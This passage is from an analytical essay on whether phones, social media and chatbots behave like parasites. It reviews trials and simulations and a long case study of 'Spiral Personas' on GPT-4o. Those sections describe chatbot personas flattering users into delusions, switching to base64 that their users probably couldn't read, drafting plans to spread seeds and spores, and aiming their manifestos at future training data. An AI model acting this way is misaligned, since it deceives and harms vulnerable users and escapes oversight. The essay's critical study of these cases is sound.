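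Whether users are being harmed is a separate question from where their minds end, so people who accept the extended-mind thesis can also condemn exploitation. In The Brains Blog's *Précis of Extended Mind-Wandering*, the philosophers Bruineberg and Fabry describe some phone use as mind-wandering that extends into the device, and connect it with platforms that compete for attention. Cardiff University's *Mind my extended mind* (2023) argues that the law might protect devices differently if they are parts of persons. A company that rigged such a device would be interfering with its owner's mind, which sounds worse than selling a bad product.

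### What to count as a cost

Biologists measure harm to a host by its losses in both survival and offspring. Some flatworm larvae destroy a snail's ability to breed but leave it alive, and the infected snail may even grow larger than a healthy one, so someone who checked only its size and survival would miss the harm.

Brown and Brooks count effects on attention, sleep, relationships and mood, rather than on survival and reproduction. By the biological measure, a phone that monitors blood sugar and can call an ambulance might well be a mutualist, even if its owner spends two hours a day watching videos they regret. Boudry and Hofhuis had already set that measure aside when they declined to call contraception a parasite. For people, it makes more sense to count wellbeing and their own goals.

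Measuring harm by effects such as lost sleep, rather than by lost offspring, limits which biological conclusions carry over. Hosts evolve resistance when the vulnerable ones leave fewer offspring. Lost sleep doesn't reliably reduce how many children people have, so the comparison gives no reason to expect that people will evolve resistance to phones. The argument about cleaner fish still applies, because it requires only that the client can notice a loss and do something about it.

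Claims about lost attention need particular care, because spending attention is not in itself a loss. A good novel may take ten hours, but those hours are a loss only if the reader would rather have spent them on something else, or would have been better off doing so.

### Who collects the gain

A louse uses its host's blood to reproduce, but a phone gains nothing from its owner's attention. The comparison therefore works only if "parasite" refers to something other than the phone.

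| Proposed parasite | What it gains | How well the comparison fits |
|---|---|---|
| The phone | Nothing | Poorly, because half of the definition is missing |
| A feature, such as endless scrolling | More copies, if engineers keep it and rivals imitate it | Fairly well, if the feature spreads because it holds users against their wishes |
| The company | Advertising income and data | Well enough, but "exploitation" already describes one group of people profiting at another's expense |

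Another commenter on Hacker News objected that a phone is not autonomous and does nothing once its owner turns it off. This objection is weaker than the objection that the phone gains nothing, because a virus particle is also inert outside a cell, and biologists still classify viruses as parasites.

Brown and Brooks mostly have the company in mind, and its behaviour can be explained almost entirely without the parasite analogy. An estate agent who steers buyers towards the homes that pay the highest commission, for example, is exploiting them. Economists already expect trouble when buyers know less than sellers and find it hard to leave. These are the same problems of detection and response that Brown and Brooks draw from the reef.

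The comparison with parasites adds most when nobody planned the harm. Suppose a company tests two versions of its app every week and keeps the one that people use for longer. After a year, the app may depend heavily on making users angry or lonely, even if none of its designers wanted that. Calling this "exploitation" suggests a plan, but a parasite can harm its host without one. If this is how the harm arises, choosing versions by a different measure would change the app far more than replacing the designers with kinder people. An economist could reach the same conclusion by studying the company's incentives, so even here biology can help suggest the explanation but isn't needed for it.

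### Harm compared with what

An app does net harm if it leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it, so a list of its bad effects can't establish net harm. Suppose someone rates their mood at 5 out of 10 after an hour on an app. If they would otherwise have watched television and ended up at 4, the app helped. If they would have seen a friend and ended up at 7, the app left them two points worse off.

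Comparing users with non-users doesn't show whether the app is harmful either, because unhappy people may turn to the app more. Biologists face the same problem when weak animals pick up more parasites. They can deal with it by giving randomly chosen animals a drug that clears their parasites and comparing them with untreated ones. The equivalent for social media is to pay randomly chosen people to leave.

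In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and three other economists tested how Facebook affects its users' wellbeing by paying some American users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their wellbeing improved by about 0.09 standard deviations compared with the control group. This was a small improvement, since a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.

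Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, report a much larger pair of trials, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. Before the 2020 presidential election, the researchers paid 27 per cent of them to stay off it for six weeks and the rest for only the first week. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

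The longer break from Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move a person from the middle of the control group to just above the 52nd percentile. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for testing many outcomes. For comparison, they cite an average improvement of 0.27 standard deviations from psychological interventions. A small average can still include large effects on a few people. If 6 per cent of users improved by a whole standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would also be 0.06. Exploratory analysis suggested larger effects of Facebook on people over 35 and of Instagram on women aged 18 to 24.

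Phone tracking showed that most of the time participants saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, went to other apps. The trials therefore compare Facebook and Instagram mainly with other apps. Similarly, if a biologist cleared one parasite from an animal and others took its place, the result could show that the first was slightly worse than the others, but not what the animal would be like without parasites. The trials neither confirm nor refute Brown and Brooks's claim about phones.

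There are other reasons for caution. Participants agreed to leave for $25 a week, so the trials left out people who valued the platforms more. Everyone also knew they were in an experiment. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns both platforms, although the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text. The trials also took scattered individuals off the platforms while their friends stayed.

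### When everyone would rather leave together

Someone who wishes a social media platform did not exist may still be worse off quitting it alone than staying. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which college students made choices about TikTok and Instagram with real money at stake. The usual economic measure of a product's benefit is how much a user would need to be paid to give it up while others keep using it. By that measure, the platforms made students better off. When the researchers also counted the harm to non-users of being left out, the overall effect was negative.

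An early brief on *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* gives figures, which may differ from those in the published version.

| Choice for an active user | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leave while others in the network stay | Would need to receive $59 | Would need to receive $47 |
| Leave along with everyone else in the network | Would pay $28 | Would pay $10 |

The same app thus looks like a mutualist in the first row and a parasite in the second, though only the alternative it is compared with has changed. The figures are averages, however. The brief estimates that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users are worse off because that platform exists.

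*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment covering more than 1,000 American students and a four-week shutdown across a campus. The researchers asked students why they used a product they wished everyone would lose, and the most common answer was fear of missing out.

These results support half of Brown and Brooks's argument about policing. Individual users have trouble responding, and collective action could help them. But the students already recognised that they would be better off without the platform, so teaching people to detect exploitation would not have freed them. Brown has also studied what biologists call cultural fitness traps, in which people struggle to opt out of a rewarding and widespread practice even when it has bad consequences. That idea fits what the students described better than the comparison with a louse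 does. An economic trap can also arise without a deceitful company, since a harmless fashion could have the same effect if people suffered for being the only one without it.

### Trials of chatbot use

People use chatbots to write code, practise a language or talk about a divorce, so a single figure for the harm would mean little. Two trials from 2025 show that results depend heavily on which chatbot is tested and what it is compared with.

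Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI reported a randomised trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, to depend on it more emotionally and to socialise less. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to the chatbot more. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could compare kinds of use but couldn't measure whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

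In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders either to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list with no chatbot. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. By the ordinary definition, Therabot benefited the host. But Therabot's makers built it for treatment and monitored its conversations, so the result doesn't carry over to a companion app that earns more the longer people talk. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, and a trial against a human therapist might have come out differently.

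Neither trial supports calling chatbots in general parasites or mutualists. A fair test of a companion app would randomly assign some people to go without it, record what they did instead, and follow them long enough to see whether their friendships changed.

### A game between a user, a chatbot and the world

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, use a simulation to study the question, starting from a worry about dependence. Someone asks a chatbot for answers because that takes less effort than finding out directly. With less practice, finding out directly becomes harder, so the person asks more often. Meanwhile, the chatbot learns about the world from what the person types. The paper calls this characteristic of parasitism because the machine gains information and the person loses an ability.

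Their model has three parts, each of which can be in one of two states.

| Part | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| User | Little knowledge of the task | Good knowledge of the task |
| Machine | A weaker model | A stronger model |
| Environment | Simple | Complex |

In each round the user sends a prompt, the machine replies and all three states may change. The simulated user learns by trial and error which prompts lead to higher rewards. Chance also plays a part. To find the probability that the user will have good knowledge in the next round, the program adds up the influences of the user's current state, the machine's reply and the environment, each multiplied by a weight. It then converts the total, *x*, into a probability:

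σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

A total of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, 2 gives 88 per cent and 5 gives 99.3 per cent. The machine and the environment follow similar formulas. Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the weights by hand.

The researchers use three measures from information theory to describe what happens. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information measures how much knowing one state reduces uncertainty about another. If the user and the machine each spend half their time in each of two states, it is 1 bit when their states always match and 0 when they are unrelated. Transfer entropy adds direction by measuring how much the machine's past helps predict the user's next state beyond what the user's own past reveals. The researchers can also calculate it from user to machine.

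In the run they label parasitic, Hu-Bolz and Stovold gave the machine's influence on the user a weight of 0.1 and its influence on its own next state a weight of 5. Over 50 repetitions, the user's entropy stayed high while the machine's fell. Mutual information peaked early and then dropped. Transfer entropy showed strong influence from the user to the machine and very little in the other direction. They interpret this as a machine that briefly learns from the user and then settles into its own routine.

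Much of this result follows from the chosen weights. If we ignore the other influences, a weight of 0.1 raises a 50 per cent chance to only 52.5 per cent, so the machine could hardly have affected the user. With a weight of 5, a machine in state 1 would stay there 99.3 per cent of the time, and something that rarely changes has low entropy. With other weights, Hu-Bolz and Stovold's simulated users and machines were tightly coupled. The simulation shows that one-way influence is possible in such a system. Researchers would have to estimate the weights from real people to learn how often it happens. Hu-Bolz and Stovold say they have not yet calibrated the model but plan to do so with user studies.

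One-way influence is also not the same as harm. A thermometer responds to a room's temperature and hardly affects it, but that doesn't make it a parasite. A user who gives a chatbot information still has that information, and the run didn't separately measure what the user lost. The run even points away from the original worry that people rely on the machine too much, because this simulated user barely responds to it. A better test of that worry would have people do a task without help after several weeks of using a chatbot, and compare them with people who had practised without one.

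### Living off other people's work

Some critics who call technology companies parasites identify a different host. Ted Gioia complains in The Honest Broker, his newsletter on music and culture, that the big platforms live off writers, musicians and newspapers. In his account, a parasite lets someone else pay to develop a market, then cuts them off at the last moment, for example at the point of sale. He argues that Facebook, Google, Spotify and TikTok create almost nothing themselves. One of his examples is a woman with 713,000 TikTok followers and 11 million video views who received $1.85 over five months. He makes the same charge against AI companies that train models on books, pictures and music without paying for them.

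This economic sense of the word is about unpaid work and lost income. A listener may love a music service that leaves musicians poorer, so evidence about users' wellbeing can't settle the complaint. Net harm is again hard to show, because someone would need to estimate what creators would have earned if the platform had not existed or had paid them on different terms. The woman on TikTok earned almost nothing from the company, but she might have reached far fewer people without it. Gioia notes that well-paid influencers make most of their money from merchandise and brand deals rather than from the platform. A newspaper may gain readers through a search engine and lose advertising to the company that runs it.

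Gioia also uses biology to predict a collapse. He says 10 per cent of animal species are parasites and asks what would happen if the number rose to 30, 50 or 70 per cent. A count of species doesn't measure how much parasites take from their hosts, and it has no clear counterpart in an economy, where one company can take more than a thousand small ones do. His proposals don't depend on the biology. They include payment for training data, a ban on training on work without permission, clearer accounts of how platforms pay creators, and enforcement of competition law. Describing the problem as "using people's work without paying them" would support the same proposals and direct attention to contracts and copyright, where the dispute has to be settled.

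Calling a technology a parasite doesn't establish that it harms anyone. Social media does some measurable harm, which looks small when one person swaps one app for another and larger when a whole group could leave together. Whether chatbots harm their users depends on the product, and there is still little evidence. In most of these cases, "exploitation by a company" explains as much as "parasite" and makes it clearer who benefits.

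## A worked case: chatbot personas described as parasites

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) proposes that the parasite is the chatbot's persona, whereas with phones and social media the obvious candidate is the company. Lopez had read through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts, looking for people who had developed psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, while using chatbots. Far more often, Lopez found people who believed they had "awakened" a conscious being in ChatGPT and were posting long texts on its behalf.

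These personas were oddly alike. They wrote about spirals and about recursion, in which a process is applied to its own output. They ended messages with strings of alchemical symbols, and many mentioned "the Ache", apparently the pain of losing continuity when a chat ends. Lopez named them Spiral Personas. Most originated with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI had released in May 2024. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few after that, and a sudden increase at the start of April.

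### The life cycle

Lopez arranged the typical history by month, while warning that the timing varied and that the stages did not always come in this order.

| Month in 2025 | What Lopez saw |
|---|---|
| April | A user, sometimes with a long-dormant Reddit account, reports that ChatGPT has awakened or that a being has "emerged" in it |
| May | The user introduces the persona on forums about AI sentience and posts its manifesto. The two call themselves a "dyad", and the user's earlier interests fade from the account |
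| June | The pair begin a project, such as a website, a treatise, a campaign for AI rights, or the spreading of seeds and spores |
| July | AI now writes nearly everything on the account. Some users paste replies back and forth so that two personas can converse |
| August | OpenAI retires GPT-4o on 7 August, and the posting cools off. Many users grieve, and OpenAI restores the model within days after they campaign for it |

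A seed is a short prompt meant to call up another such persona in anyone's chatbot. A spore is a file that describes a particular persona, so that its user can restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced a persona with the right manner. Many of the manifestos had the stated aim of getting into later models' training data.

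In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their users probably couldn't read it. Lopez quotes some of the decoded text in *Parasitic AI* (2026), a follow-up written for CivAI, a non-profit that educates the public about AI. The text includes a publicity schedule of three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two Medium articles a week. A recruit's first task was to paste a seed-like text into several AI systems and report back. This is the closest thing in the material to a deliberate plan for spreading, but it isn't evidence that anyone carried the plan out.

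### Suspected causes

Lopez considered three changes to ChatGPT as possible causes of the increase in cases. Many people blamed an extremely flattering version, which Lopez dates to 28 April, but the cases had begun to multiply about four weeks earlier. An update on 27 March fits the timing best. Another, on 10 April, let ChatGPT remember past chats, which users said helped their personas, but it also came after the increase.

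Three things seemed to predict who would be affected: heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics; mental illness, neurodivergence or a brain injury; and an interest in mysticism or pseudoscience. To Lopez's surprise, using AI for sexual or romantic role-play did not seem to matter. This all comes from accounts by people who already had a persona. To show that cannabis use, for example, predicts who is affected, Lopez would have needed to know how common it is among similar ChatGPT users who never awakened a persona.

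### What a reading of Reddit can establish

At the time of the report, Lopez had recorded 115 cases and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and some tens of thousands. A reader suggested that it could exceed a million if affected people post as rarely as everyone else does. The guesses differ so much because nobody knows how much personas prompt their users to post. The recorded cases exclude people who kept their conversations private. About 30 per cent of the accounts were new, so they showed nothing about the user's life beforehand.

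Lopez also had few full conversations, and only one good transcript of a persona inducing "psychosis", in the loose sense of strong delusions. Most of the other evidence is posts that the AI had helped to write. How often the projects occur is also uncertain. The first report calls them "a very consistent development", while the follow-up puts them at about 30 per cent of cases.

The claim that most cases are parasitic is based on the same reading. Lopez writes that many cases are fairly benign and that the effects range from preventing a suicide to causing one, but thinks most are harmful, mainly because the personas reinforce false beliefs. When a reader asked what those beliefs were, Lopez replied that discussing individuals might expose them to hostility. Lopez had tried to write that most instances were harmless but "couldn't honestly say that". The claim is an informed impression from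 someone who spent about a month on the material, not a measurement, and it includes no comparison with what the same people would otherwise have believed or done.

### Host, benefit, harm and transmission

Lopez's definition of a parasitic persona is stricter than the title suggests. A persona that feeds someone's false beliefs is only sycophantic: it flatters and agrees too readily. It becomes parasitic when feeding those beliefs also helps more such personas to appear. The comparison therefore requires evidence of spread as well as harm.

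| Part of the comparison | Lopez's candidate | How well the evidence supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Parasite | The persona, with the model as the medium it lives in | Partly. Users can move a persona between models, but one model started most cases |
| Host | The user, who supplies time, an account and the copying | Well |
| Benefit | More conversations, more copies and the return of GPT-4o | Partly. Copies exist, but a persona has no survival or offspring that anyone has defined |
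| Harm | False beliefs, mania and dependence | Well for some individuals, but nobody has measured it for the group |
| Transmission | Seeds, spores and posts that later models may learn from | Weakly, because most cases seem to have begun without a seed |

*On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a critical response, objects to the first row. Other models could keep a persona going but rarely started one, while GPT-4o often did. That difference must come from how OpenAI built and trained GPT-4o, so the model can't be a passive medium. Similarly, if nearly all the first cases in an outbreak came from one farm, a biologist wouldn't explain the outbreak by the germ alone.

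The last row matters most. In the follow-up, Lopez says that the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously. In the first report, Lopez describes users who were upset to find other people posting "their" insights and suspected theft, and takes this as a sign that the themes arose independently in most cases. If they did, the users resemble the wedding guests who all ate the same chicken, because they had a model in common.

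One reader suggested prions as a better comparison. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold when it touches them. It passes on very little information, because those proteins could already fold that way. A seed might likewise trigger behavior the model was already prone to. Researchers could test this by putting an invented name or symbol into a seed, like the misspelling in a chain letter, and checking whether the new persona kept it and copied it into its own seeds. If the detail vanished and the spirals returned anyway, the seed would be a trigger rather than a replicator.

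Lopez's test of the symbols suggests that they copy poorly. Lopez asked several models to translate a message made of emoji, telling them only that it was meant for an AI. Most of the translations shared a vague theme of free thought and community but differed on nearly everything else. Spores copy better because they are plain text. One reader described having boundless energy, little sleep and grand theories from April to June 2025, which other readers recognised as mania. This person had condensed a persona into a short text and reported that pasting it into Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi brought the same character back. This is real copying, but it was done deliberately by a person who already knew the character.

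### Prevalence and clinical evidence

No published study has counted Spiral Personas. The nearest figures concern delusions and psychosis among chatbot users, which Lopez regards as related but distinct.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The Decoder points out that, with 800 million weekly users, the first figure means about 560,000 people. That number includes people who would have been ill without a chatbot. OpenAI also warns about false alarms. If a condition affects one person in 10,000, a test that wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000 will raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

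Medical records bear more directly on harm. Fortune (2026) reports that Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness. According to PsyPost, they found 38 patients, about 7 in 10,000, for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences, including 11 whose delusions grew worse. Aarhus University's *New research* notes that such entries became clearly more common over time. But the search ended in June 2025, according to *AI in Healthcare* (2026), so it covered only the first months of the persona wave.

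Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28, or 0.013 per cent, whose psychotic symptoms had worsened with chatbot use. Seventeen of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28. It seemed to bring on symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 cases.

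Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, but that alone isn't evidence that this model was especially to blame, because the months after its release make up more than half of the period studied and chatbot use was growing throughout. Both searches probably missed cases, since they depend on staff having asked about chatbots and written down the answer.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on full conversations, which Lopez mostly lacked. It covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers used a language model to label the messages, and its labels matched those of human readers 78 per cent of the time. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21 per cent of their messages, and all 19 users came to treat them as sentient. One user obtained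 what was effectively a spore, a text meant to preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it. Others held rituals to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot.

The logs contain real examples of parts of Lopez's pattern, but they can't be used to estimate how common those parts are, since many participants came from a support group or from press stories. Delusions also took other forms. About half the logs involved supposed scientific breakthroughs, such as faster-than-light travel. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties, with no personal or family history of mental illness, who came to believe that he could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. He fell ill over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, and the chatbot consistently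 supported his beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital he was well and working full time.

A single case can't separate a chatbot's effect from other influences in a person's life. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man whose episode they attribute to drugs, although the chatbot backed up his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Someone reading only his posts might have blamed the chatbot for the whole episode. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that such reports suggest possible mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

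### Training that rewards agreement

The simplest alternative to the parasite explanation is that the chatbot agrees too much, and this doesn't require anything to pass from one user to another. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) explains that developers train chatbots partly on users' feedback, and that users often prefer agreeable replies. For example, a user mentions a mystical idea, the chatbot praises and extends it, and the user returns with a bolder version. In the paper's mathematical model, even a perfectly rational user could become confident of something false this way.

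*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions to a range of older and newer models, and scored the replies. GPT-4o gave delusional replies about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, and 16 per cent for the later GPT-5.4. The tendency varies a great deal between models from one company, as we would expect if training is responsible. Adding 100 earlier messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, which gives some support to the suspicion about ChatGPT's memory. The researchers chose these conversations because they had gone badly, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

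Agreement can explain why some personas took up whatever their users brought to them. Lopez found a few that opposed Spiralism, and they seemed to mirror their users' views. The tariff delusion also fits this explanation. But agreement doesn't explain why so many strangers ended up with spirals. Researchers could measure how much of the behaviour comes from rewarding agreement by training two versions of one model, one with users' ratings and one without.

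### A tendency already in the models

The spirals may come from the models themselves. Anthropic reported that conversations between copies of its model Claude Opus 4 tended to drift towards gratitude, mysticism and talk of consciousness, which it called the "spiritual bliss" attractor. One sample consists of rows of spiral emoji around phrases such as "all gratitude in one spiral". No user had steered the model there, and Lopez thinks this is the same phenomenon.

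The reason spirals appear is unclear. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the imagery reflects the structure of the interaction, in which each output feeds the next. Some of Lopez's readers got similar passages from 2023 models, but they were looking for them. A tendency in the model can't explain the timing by itself, because GPT-4o had been available for almost a year before the jump in April 2025. Something must have triggered this tendency, most likely an update.

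The critical response to Lopez proposes two tests. The first is to ask models from before 2025 neutral questions about the gap between chats. If they too produce the Ache, the tendency came before the posts. The second is to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the Spiralist posts. If only the model trained on the posts produced spirals, the posts would be reproducing themselves through training, much as Lopez feared. That route is plausible, given an example cited in *Philosophical vertigo*. In 2024 academics invented an eye condition and described it in two obviously bogus papers, and chatbots later told users the condition was real.

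Starting a persona and sustaining one also need separate tests. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, opens some of its test conversations with "spiral tropes" and counts how often the replies push back or escalate. These conversations can show how readily a chatbot goes along with the theme, but not whether it would have raised the theme unprompted.

### Misplaced altruism

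Another of Lopez's readers argued that the users are trying to help. If someone believes that a conscious being is trapped in a chat window and that posting its words will save it, they have an ordinary reason to post them. The reader compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that describes how the Bible gets people to copy it but never mentions that they think it is true.

Lopez replied that a parasite's host may feel happy, and imagined an ant that is infected with a mind-altering fungus and eager to share the feeling. This is a fair point, since biologists call the cuckoo a parasite even though a reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is showing normal parental care. But the label fits the cuckoo because the chick gains a meal and the warbler loses its brood. With personas, both the gain and the loss are still in dispute, whereas researchers could ask users about their beliefs.

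Lopez also thinks altruism is only part of the motive, because the personas inflate users' sense of their own importance. An experiment could separate the two motives. If people act from altruism, a persona that pleads for help without praising them should get about as much help as one that calls them chosen. Altruists should also stop helping once they no longer believe the persona is conscious. One user in the follow-up did stop after six months, when a newer model challenged the story and ChatGPT then admitted it had been performing. Lopez suspects the admission was just another agreeable answer.

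### Role-play

The rival explanation is that the users are role-playing, as the model in one sense always is when it produces a persona. If so, a manifesto on Reddit is closer to fan fiction than to a symptom. Lopez's readers noticed echoes of internet horror fiction, such as forbidden texts and endless libraries, and some personas wrote plans for replacing civilisation that Lopez found very silly.

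Role-play probably explains some of the accounts, but posts alone can't show how many. This explanation would gain support if most users, interviewed away from the forums, readily described the persona as a game and had kept up their jobs and friendships. It can't explain the clinical cases, such as the student with the tariff theory, who contacted several politicians and ended up in a psychiatric ward.

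### A test from the withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawals of GPT-4o provide a rough test of whether the personas depended on that model. About half the accounts that Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after the model was retired in August 2025. This suggests that the model mattered, but some accounts would have gone quiet anyway, and GPT-4o came back within days. The Insider (2026), a Russian-language news outlet, reports that OpenAI removed it from the ChatGPT app on 13 February 2026. Comparing the number of new cases before and after that date would be more informative. New cases should have become rare if GPT-4o's training was the cause, but continued on other models if seeds and spores were spreading the personas.

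Until someone makes that count, "parasite" is a hypothesis about a minority of cases, where a user spreads a persona's text to their own detriment and other people's chatbots take it up. In the other cases, the model's agreeableness and tendency towards spirals explain why strangers' personas resemble each other, and the users' belief that they were helping explains much of the posting. Some users were harmed, whichever description is right.

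## Predicting whether the harm will grow or fade

If some chatbot personas do spread like parasites, we would want to know whether they will become more or less harmful over time. According to current theory in biology, a parasite's harm can grow, fade or settle somewhere in between, depending on how the parasite spreads. Biologists used to think, as many people still do, that parasites grow milder because one that kills its host loses its home. In February 2026 Raymond Douglas used the newer theory to predict what would happen to Lopez's personas, and suggested checking in late 2026.

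### Why parasites don't simply become mild

Smallpox, tuberculosis and malaria have killed people throughout recorded history, as Walther and Ewald (2004) point out in *Pathogen survival in the external environment and the evolution of virulence*. Bacteria can evolve resistance to an antibiotic within months, so these diseases have had plenty of time to become harmless.

Parasites haven't all evolved to be harmless because strains compete with each other. Suppose one strain kills its host in a month but infects five people first, while a milder one lasts a year and infects three. The deadlier strain will spread faster, even though it kills its hosts. Multiplying quickly inside a host tends to help a parasite reach new hosts, but it also makes the host more likely to die early. According to the trade-off hypothesis, which biologists developed in the early 1980s, natural selection balances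 these two effects.

Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, explain the idea with the formula for R0. In slightly simpler notation, it is

R0 = *b*(*v*)/(*m* + *r* + *v*)

Here *v* is virulence, the added death rate, *m* is the rate at which hosts die of other causes, and *r* is the rate at which they recover. The function *b*(*v*) is the number of new infections one infected host causes per year when everyone else is susceptible, and it may depend on virulence. An infection ends when the host recovers or dies, so it lasts 1/(*m* + *r* + *v*) years on average.

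If *b* rises as the square root of *v*, a parasite has to become four times as virulent to spread twice as fast. Raising *v* by 1 per cent then raises *b* by about 0.5 per cent. R0 peaks when this also raises the denominator, *m* + *r* + *v*, by about 0.5 per cent. That happens when *v* is half of the denominator, so the peak is at *v* = *m* + *r*.

With *m* = 0.1, *r* = 0.3 and *b* = 4√*v*, the peak is at 0.4.

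| Virulence | New infections per year | Average length of infection | R0 | Hosts the infection kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.26 | 2 years | 2.53 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 2.53 | 15 months | 3.16 | 50% |
| 1.6 | 5.06 | 6 months | 2.53 | 80% |

In the simplest models, where catching one strain protects against the rest, the strain with the highest R0 eventually displaces the others. It spreads until 1/3.16 of hosts, or about 32 per cent, are still susceptible. At that point each of its cases causes one new case. A case of either of the other strains causes only about 0.8 new cases (2.53 × 0.32), so both die out.

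The winning strain in this example kills half its hosts. That share depends on how *b* rises with *v*. If *b* rose as *v* to the power of 0.9, the winner would kill 90 per cent. If *b* rose in direct proportion to *v*, there would be no peak and, as *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* notes, virulence would evolve to its maximum. The old expectation that parasites become mild holds only if harming the host does nothing to help the parasite spread or last.

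The peak also depends on conditions outside the parasite. If hosts' natural death rate rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the peak would move from 0.4 to 0.8, because a parasite loses less by harming a host that would soon die anyway.

The strain that does best early in an epidemic can also differ from the one that eventually dominates. While nearly everyone is susceptible, the strain with the highest growth rate, *b* − (*m* + *r* + *v*), spreads fastest. With the same numbers, this rate is 1.7 a year for a virulence of 0.4 and 3.6 for a virulence of 4, although the deadlier strain's R0 is only 1.8. *Evolution of Virulence in Emerging Epidemics* reports a test of this effect with a virus that infects bacteria and can lie dormant in them. A virulent mutant did much better than the dormant form early in the epidemic but lost to it as infections became common.

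### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The best-known case of a virus becoming milder began in Australia in 1950, when the authorities released myxoma virus to control European rabbits. The virus causes a largely harmless skin growth in its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti, but the released strain killed an estimated 99.8 per cent of the European rabbits it infected.

The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected virus from the field over the following decades and tested it in laboratory rabbits. Wild rabbits were evolving resistance, so deaths among them would not have shown whether the virus or the rabbits had changed. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that slightly weaker strains dominated within two years, even though people kept releasing the original strain. They still killed 90 to 99 per cent of infected rabbits.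 According to *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain*, most of the weaker strains killed 70 to 95 per cent.

The weaker strains outcompeted the deadlier ones because mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on the skin of living rabbits, and a rabbit that survived longer infected more mosquitoes. *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* explains that much milder strains also spread poorly, because the rabbit's immune system could control them. According to *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs*, researchers first described the trade-off as one between virulence and recovery. In the formula, the recovery rate *r* falls as virulence *v* rises, so a mild strain has less time to spread because rabbits recover, and a
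 severe strain has less time because they die.

The virus did not stay at that level. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* describes viruses from the 1990s that caused the immune system to collapse in laboratory rabbits. Some killed faster than the strain released in 1950. The researchers interpret this as the virus adapting to rabbits that had become resistant. Someone who had studied only the first few years would have wrongly predicted that the harm would keep fading.

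### How well the trade-off holds up

Biologists disagree about how widely the trade-off seen in myxoma virus applies to other pathogens. *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission* (Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues, 2019) searched 6,122 studies of animal diseases and found only 29 with usable data.

| Relationship | Studies | Result |
|---|---|---|
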